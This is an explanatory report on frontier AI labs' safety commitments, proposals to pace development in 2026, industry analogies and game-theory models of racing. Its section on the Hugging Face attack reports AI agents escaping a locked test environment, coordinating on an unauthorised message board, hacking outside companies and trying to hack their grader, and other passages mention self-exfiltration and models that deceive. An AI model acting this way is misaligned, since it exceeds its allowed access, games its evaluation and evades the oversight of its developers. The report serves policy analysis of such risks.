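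OpenAI still called this policy the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the policy, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems and a forthcoming model, Astra, possibly reached a critical level of hacking ability. The clause on rivals may therefore change too.

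Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader version of the same idea. In the 2025 text, the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The framework's reason is that certain protections do little for society unless everyone applies them. If Google secures the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, Google's security hasn't prevented much.

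A lab has some reason to relax a safeguard that a competitor lacks. If it holds back alone, it loses customers and influence to the less careful lab, and the public faces the danger anyway. But when several labs reason this way, each lab that relaxes the safeguard gives the next one another example to cite, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone.

Open-weight models make the problem worse, because they trail closed models by only a few months and users can remove their safeguards. An American lab might often be able to argue honestly that a rival had released a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's requirement that a change must not add much risk would not block many of these cases, because it is hard to add much to a risk that already exists. Each lab also judges for itself whether its rival's safeguards are good enough.

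A promise that depends on rivals can still have value. If two labs would each keep a safeguard as long as the other did, they could make a deal, provided each can find out what the other is doing. The current clauses give them no way to find out. Google's clause doesn't specify which organisations it refers to, and no one is responsible for telling Google whether Z.ai, for example, has adopted similar protocols.

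### Rewriting the promise

A lab can also change its policy. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central promise was that if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until those safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the most demanding safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic would still delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it believed both that it led the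 field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised more disclosure, including regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals.

Anthropic explained the revision publicly, as the Seoul text requires. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise to shelve a model that the lab can't make safe, because that promise had no exception for a lab that is behind its competitors.

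The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors as the reason. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused the companies of planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

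Later events in 2026 don't entirely fit that accusation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and began to require stronger evidence of safe behaviour before a model moves to the next stage. So a lab can act cautiously even when its written promises have weakened. But OpenAI tightened its rules after one of its models had broken into another company, and that accident looks like a more likely cause than anything OpenAI signed at Seoul.

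### What happens when prevention fails

Even if every lab followed its policy exactly, the labs might not know how to act together in an emergency. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha argues that the policies concentrate on preventing harm inside one company and offer little once prevention has failed. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a lab but then fails to improve itself, a case for which current policies have no clear trigger. The lab, the government and the cloud company whose servers the copy was using would have to work out who should do what while the model was running.

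Mengesha argues that each company leaves preparation to the others because the company that prepares pays for it, while everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes this worse. He cites experiments modelled on climate change in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know exactly where the danger point lay, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to avoid the disaster. AI labs disagree about where the danger point is, and they can't tell what their rivals would do if they reached it.

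He proposes a registry. A public authority would write a set of emergency scenarios, and labs, cloud providers and agencies would each file a plan in advance, listing the events that would make them act, the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if one of its trigger events occurred and it did nothing.

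Mengesha argues by analogy with nuclear safety and disease control, and has no data on whether such a registry would work for AI. He admits that companies could file impressive plans they cannot carry out. He also thinks a global version is unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and suggests starting within one country or between two friendly ones. That would leave out the Chinese labs at first, although compatible procedures might make it easier to add them later.

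### What companies would have done anyway

None of this research can separate the effect of a promise from other influences on the companies. A lab that tests its models thoroughly may do so because it promised to, or because its customers insist, its staff care, or its lawyers fear a lawsuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that companies report whether they changed anything because of a commitment.

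The companies that sign are also a skewed sample. A lab that already tests its models has little to lose by promising to test them, so signatories could look better than non-signatories even if the promise had no effect. If there were thousands of companies, researchers could compare signatories with similar non-signatories before and after an agreement. That comparison is difficult for frontier labs because there are perhaps two dozen of them, and most of the largest American ones signed the same texts in the same months.

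New laws have since made the effect of these agreements even harder to judge. When OpenAI (2026) published an additional governance framework in May, it said the document explained how its practices fit a new Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. A policy that appears in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the Seoul commitments worked. The commitments might also have influenced the laws, because lawmakers built on safety policies that companies had already written, and regulators can sometimes hold a company to a promise it has published. An agreement could matter a lot in these ways even if a study of compliance suggested it had little effect.

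### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry has thousands of sites to compare and a measure of harm that the companies didn't choose, both of which AI lacks. In 1984 a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning that every member had to accept.

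*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. US law had required plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, so the researchers could track members and non-members over a decade, adjusting for size and type of production. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than comparable companies that stayed out, and they then improved more slowly.

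Some companies probably joined for the reputation and let others do the work. In those years, members faced no compulsory outside audits or explicit penalties for falling short. King and Lenox concluded that industries will struggle to regulate themselves without sanctions.

Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which covered the same period, they estimated that the programme cut accidents by more than two thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

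If AI works the same way, voluntary promises should be most effective for things a lab already wants to do, such as stopping thieves from taking its weights or its own agents from damaging its systems. They should be least effective for measures that burden the lab and benefit outsiders, and slowing down is mostly a measure of this kind.

The studies show the value of an independent measure. Without the legal duty to report releases, the association could have kept describing the programme as a success and nobody could have proved otherwise. AI labs have no equivalent figure that they must all report. The studies don't show that outside checking would have fixed the pollution problem, because the association made independent certification compulsory only in the mid-2000s, after the years studied.

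### Screening orders for dangerous DNA

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is a closer parallel to AI labs, because its members are commercial rivals in several countries, including the United States and China. They make DNA to order. A customer could in principle order the pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them, so in 2009 a group of leading producers agreed on a common screening procedure. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, verify the customer's identity, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders. The members, who have included BGI in China, account for most of the world market by the consortium's own estimate.

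The consortium got competing American and Chinese companies to accept a shared security rule that costs them money, without a treaty. AI labs haven't achieved as much. The rule is modest, though, because screening doesn't require a company to stop making better DNA or to tell its rivals how it does so, and it affects very few honest customers.

It is unclear how well the screening works. No one has published a reliable count of the dangerous orders it has stopped or deterred. In a test described in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent the DNA. Some of the suppliers were outside the consortium, so the result does not measure the performance of its members alone. It still suggests that published screening procedures can fail in practice.

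The consortium's only sanction is exclusion, which is weak because an excluded company can keep selling DNA in countries where screening is optional. Customers could impose a stronger one. In 2024 the American government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen, and suppliers that don't screen would have lost a large part of the market. A new administration ordered the policy rewritten in May 2025. Outside testing has been more useful than sanctions so far, but most of it has come from researchers working on their own initiative.

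The network is good at passing on warnings. A team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. Before publishing the method in the journal *Science* in 2025, they told the consortium and the software's makers, several of whom improved their products. A small fraction of the redesigned toxins still escaped detection. Everyone who received the warning had a reason to act on it, and no one fell behind a competitor by doing so.

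### American and Russian nuclear laboratories

American and Russian weapons scientists went further than either industry, since they worked directly with people who had spent their careers preparing for war against them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian laboratories were short of money, and some guarded nuclear material with little more than fences and padlocks. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited their counterparts in the closed Russian weapons cities, and the Russian directors visited the American laboratories. The two sides then ran joint physics experiments.

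In 1994 the US Department of Energy let its laboratories sign contracts directly with Russian institutes to improve the security of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The two governments already had an official programme for this, but arguments about access and terms had slowed it. The scientists moved faster, and started at less sensitive places, such as the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. They installed sensors, barriers and better systems for tracking material, often using Russian equipment. The Department of Energy later merged the two programmes.

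By February 2001, complete or partly complete systems protected 192 of the 603 tonnes of material that American officials considered at risk of theft, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material Improving* (2001). That figure covers the combined programme, and Russia might have protected some of the material by itself as its economy recovered.

Outside checking did matter here. The American teams wanted to see the work they were paying for and could withhold money if they weren't satisfied, which gave them some leverage over individual contracts. Their need for access also limited the programme. Despite the scientists' good relations, Russian officials wouldn't let foreigners into many of the most sensitive buildings, and work there stalled.

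AI labs would lack some of the conditions that made this cooperation possible. The Russian institutes needed American money, while Alibaba and Z.ai don't depend on American labs to pay for their security. The nuclear scientists also weren't competing for customers, and better locks in Russia made both countries safer without limiting either one's weapons. Even so, the cooperation depended on political relations, which broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By the end of that year, Moscow had ended most of the joint security work.

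## What came of the 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each publicly called for AI development to slow down or agreed with a rival who had. They still haven't agreed on a limit. Two of the labs have given outside evaluators access, six companies have promised audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each independently held back some training for a few weeks.

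### How the idea reached the labs

Campaigners were the first to push for a slowdown. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but many other technology executives rejected the idea. In October 2025 campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

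OpenAI's leaders had suggested a milder version in May 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for some coordination among the leading developers. One option, Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported, was a collective agreement to limit how fast capabilities grow. They also thought stopping AI altogether would require something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might not work.

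The paper *Coordinated Pausing* then described how labs might pause together. A lab whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop the relevant work and notify the other labs, which would stop similar work too. All of them would resume once adequate safeguards were in place. In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent thought that a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

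The lab heads became open to slowing development once their own models began to do much of the work of building the next ones. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also asked for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

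### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios. One was Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

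Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, along with recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. He is more worried that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the software grading them. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

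That forecast is one executive's judgement, and nobody has a good way to test it in advance. But the incident supports the case for pacing even if he is wrong about the timing. The attack happened during a test, before OpenAI had released the model, so a rule that only delayed releases wouldn't have prevented it. Amodei also says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

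### The employees' letter

Later in July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical, legal and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request concerns AI research carried out by AI systems, rather than AI in general. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody currently has the means to slow everyone at once. They set no deadline or cap, and didn't say which countries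 should take part.

The caution was probably deliberate. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political climate might explain it. The government had recently begun to control access to new models. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

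Vague wording makes a letter easier to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would accept a particular limit. The signatories who added comments wanted somewhat different things. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that labs would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing could only work internationally and that doing it badly could make matters worse.

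On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the labs, urging them to start working together (New York State Assembly, 2026). They argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on September 12, days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that the labs might not be able to control what they were building. Amodei wrote that proposals to slow down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study such behaviour. He thinks delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent the extra time on safety research.

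He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team from outside continuing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators look at how the lab trains its models as well as at the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects this to need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
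- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators at Anthropic were to get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of its internal risk teams, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. They could also publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial approval. But Anthropic hires them, so they are less independent than the bank supervisors Amodei uses as a model.

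Anthropic's only firm promise was therefore to let evaluators observe it. That could make a later limit easier to enforce, but it doesn't restrict how fast a lab can go. The limits come under the other two steps, which Anthropic can't carry out alone.

### What the other labs agreed to

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared the four labs' proposals and found that no two were the same. Both accounts are fair, but a reader of the first could easily think that the labs had made a deal.

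OpenAI went furthest. Altman agreed that labs needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that he added the next day that OpenAI saw no need to wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he accepted that OpenAI would have to progress more slowly than it could. The company had begun to write a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the work is safe) before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. He thought government help was most clearly needed for coordination between countries.

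Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work. He didn't promise to admit evaluators. Instead, he returned to his July 14 proposal for an American standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would supervise. It would resemble FINRA, the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Labs would give the body their frontier models up to 30 days before launch, and it would test them for hacking ability, biological risks, weak safeguards and signs of deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to sell a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if it thought that necessary. The proposal gives a more definite mechanism for slowing down than OpenAI had offered at that point, but it doesn't commit Google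 to anything until someone creates the body.

Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", without saying about what. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he also reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that labs let competitors test new models before release. Resharing it did not commit him to doing so. Days earlier, he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as staged. He also has a commercial interest in getting on with Anthropic, which rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from him.

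So embedded evaluators were the only part of the essay that a second lab clearly adopted. Google and xAI made a firmer promise when they signed the White House Accord on September 29, but the Accord requires outside auditors rather than evaluators with employee-like access, and sets no limit on the pace of development. It also didn't create a new safety body, which the leading labs had been discussing in private, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026).

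The Accord's signatories met officials again on December 3 and added some dates. Besides the deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal standards, they aim to have an independent board committee review each company's compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Two plans on one day

On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published separate plans within hours of each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sketched a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a means of pacing the frontier. Altman and Brockman's post proposed shared industry standards based on two principles. The standards should limit how far AI can surpass people, though the limits could rise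 over time, and a lab should have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each limit.

Amodei's plan would mainly limit how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman's would limit how capable it becomes. A lab that handed most of its research to AI could break Amodei's speed limit while its models were still well below OpenAI's capability ceiling, and a lab that improved its models slowly could stay within the speed limit for years but eventually reach the ceiling. The plans would therefore work better together than either would alone, though neither company has proposed combining them.

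OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argue for a ceiling on AI capability on the grounds that even an AI that perfectly shared human aims might escape human control if people couldn't understand what it was doing. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. To pass the first threshold, a lab would have to show that it could still monitor its models, because OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. The plan builds on a November 22 essay in which Pachocki asked labs to agree on measures of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

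The plans also give government different roles. Amodei wants Congress to set the rules. Federal law would be a minimum, so states could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed it could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far AI may surpass people, and say labs shouldn't decide this alone, as Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reported. But they don't explain how society would decide, and they also leave open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

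For now, Amodei's plan seems more workable, since a law could bind labs that don't want to take part. But it needs Congress to act, whereas the labs could start on OpenAI's standards immediately. Both plans are still rough. Amodei calls his an early outline, and Altman calls his a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI's leaders also said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and asked every frontier lab to say the same. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would know when to stop.

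### The pauses

Two labs have said that they held back some of their work in 2026.

| Lab | What it held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of GPT-6 Astra | A little over two weeks, apparently in August | Its hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Safety and security work, after a research model gained limited internet access |
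| Anthropic | Pretraining (the long first stage of training) of new frontier models | Six weeks | Not connected with any incident, according to Anthropic |

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI didn't give a figure. The closest figure available is for the security work that followed the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also reportedly still on hold in mid-September.

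Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced any pause, and Google released models faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth model in seven weeks, a run that began at about the time OpenAI's pause ended. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on October 12, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that had paused, had released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.

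*The Washington Post* had already pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Releases are a poor measure of pacing, because a model that comes out in November may have finished most of its training months earlier, and a six-week delay in pretraining would affect the models of 2027. The length of the pauses is a better reason for doubt, since the longest of them lasted six weeks and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two.

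No lab held back on condition that another did the same. OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Still, the pauses show that a leading lab can stop for a few weeks without collapsing or losing its place near the top, which is relevant to companies' claims that they can't stop.

Some critics think the labs are doing far too little. In a letter, the Office of Senator Sanders accuses them of betraying their own commitments. It quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and a similar one Meta made in 2025. Anthropic has formally replaced its promise, so the dispute is partly about whether a company should be free to replace such a commitment.

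Mowshowitz welcomed the embedded evaluators but found that the labs had not given them the full access they had promised. The labs had trade secrets to protect, and letting outsiders see everything was expensive and inconvenient. He also doubted that a law requiring risk reports would do much unless someone had the power to reject a bad report.

### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the existing methods can't remove them. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography rely on different mathematics and aren't affected. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

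OpenAI and Anthropic had worked together on safety before, but on less sensitive matters. In 2025 they tested each other's models and published the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In those tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's models, but two of OpenAI's general-purpose models helped with simulated requests to plan attacks or design bioweapons.

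This time both companies reported to the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Each is also adding safeguards to stop its models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

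The episode shows that rivals can agree quickly on what to say, what to keep secret and how to protect themselves. The two companies had good reasons to agree, since attackers could have used either one's published method against both companies and their customers, and neither had to give up a product to keep quiet. The government, which both already trusted with the details, acted as a go-between. A Chinese lab that had found the same weaknesses would have had no such go-between.

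Anthropic and OpenAI didn't agree to slow down their research on cryptography, which the National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to suspend (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP took this to mean that the companies' tests were continuing. The argument is reasonable for cryptography, where finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the system. But people also use it against slowing AI research in general, which makes it awkward for two companies that want to control the pace of frontier AI development.

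### Are the leading labs protecting themselves?

Other critics say the leading labs want rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives in September. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and deliberate pacing, but said that a handful of companies must not control the frontier and that open models must be able to thrive.

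Even before the essay, smaller developers had complained that the government was keeping its rules for frontier models private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In August the White House had discussed the rules with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. A company that helps write a rule can make sure it already complies, which gives it an advantage over small companies that may not even know what the rule is.

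Amodei's own words partly support the critics. He presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. If every lab slows by the same amount, the leaders stay ahead and keep selling the best models.

Amodei replies that people have for years accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture because it supports regulation. Some of his proposals are ones that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed rather than a single winner, and argue that common standards would keep careful labs from falling behind careless ones.

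Motives are hard to establish, so asking whom each rule would burden is more useful. A ceiling on capability restricts the most capable labs first and may not affect a small developer for years. Audits and embedded evaluators cost every lab money, and OpenAI can afford them more easily than a startup can. Lawmakers could avoid much of this disadvantage to startups by applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models. Hassabis's standards body would raise a harder problem, because any new company that reached the frontier would eventually have to go through a body funded by its established competitors before selling its model in the United States.

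## If American labs slow down, do Chinese labs take the lead?

The most common objection to slowing American AI development is that Chinese labs would keep going and overtake American ones. On current estimates, American labs would probably keep their lead if they slowed down for a few months, partly because Chinese labs make much of their progress by following them. Slowing down for a year or more would be far riskier unless Chinese labs slowed too. Whether they would depends on what each side expects to gain by racing.

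### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows the American lab's payoffs in made-up units. The Chinese lab's payoffs mirror them.

| | Chinese lab holds back | Chinese lab races |
|---|---|---|
| American lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| American lab races | 3 | 2 |

The American lab does better by doing whatever the Chinese lab does. Its payoff is 4 from holding back and 3 from racing if the Chinese lab holds back, but 0 from holding back and 2 from racing if the Chinese lab races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers restraint if it can be sure the other will hold back too. The labs can settle into mutual restraint or mutual racing, depending on what they expect of each other. A lab that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects a payoff of 4p from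 restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it holds back only if p is above two thirds.

If the 3 becomes a 5, racing against a restrained rival is the best result, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they could get by holding back together. Knowing more about the rival doesn't help, since even a lab that was certain its rival would hold back would race. To hold back together, the labs would need penalties for racing.

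Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how they weigh winning against danger. A lab that is confident it can control whatever it builds will probably see a prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks a reckless race could end in disaster even for the winner is closer to an assurance game.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a table of this kind to identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

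- **High trust:** each lab is more confident that the other will cooperate, so p is higher.
- **Shared upside:** mutual restraint is worth more to both (the 4 rises).
- **Low exposure:** a lab loses less if it turns out to be holding back alone (the 0 rises).
- **Low advantage:** a lab gains less by racing while its rival holds back (the 3 falls).
- **Shared downside:** mutual racing is worse for both (the 2 falls).

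In the example, moving any one of the four payoffs one point in the right direction lowers the confidence a lab needs from two thirds to a half. Exposure is probably the easiest for American and Chinese labs to change, because they can start small. A lab that pauses for a month while its rival cheats loses much less than one that pauses for a year.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from getting to market first, don't cut safety to the minimum. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive for the company. These pressures are much weaker between an American lab and a Chinese one, since neither country's regulators can do much about a lab in the other.

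### How a lead affects safety

The two labs in the table are equals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which one team can be ahead. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

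Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by D. To overtake, the rival has to cut its safety to just below s − D. It values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, so overtaking is worth about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it values a safe result at 1 − e, where e is enmity and runs from 0 (the rival doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (the leader's success is as bad as a disaster). Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e), or s − se.

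The rival gains by overtaking whenever se is greater than D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without giving the rival a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At that level, the rival's expected payoff is 0.2 whether or not it overtakes the leader. If the lead doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. If instead the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity doubles to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader takes every precaution.

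More openness between labs isn't always safer in this model. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 56 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. Real labs know a good deal about their own models, so in this case disclosure would make them safer. But with an enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging up to 2, the risk rises from 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when both know everything.

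The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose their safety level once and can't watch each other, respond or make a deal. The first team to finish takes the whole prize, whereas Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be competing to stay ahead in a race with no end. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also disputes the winner-take-all assumption, citing data from the coding tool Cursor, where the most-used AI model changed nearly every month in 2025. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. The most important omission for American and Chinese labs is that the team behind may learn from the leader's work, in which case slowing the leader would also slow its rival.

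*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) deals with some of these problems by letting two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the best model gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The paper looks for equilibria, where neither firm gains by changing course alone. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high. In between, both are possible, much as in an assurance game. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing.

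In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing. The leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level and not too far beyond what the research can handle, both slow down. If this applies to countries, as Fudenberg and Koh think it might, Chinese labs could keep racing during an American slowdown and still accept a joint limit later. But the American government would first have to let them catch up, which it's unlikely to do willingly.

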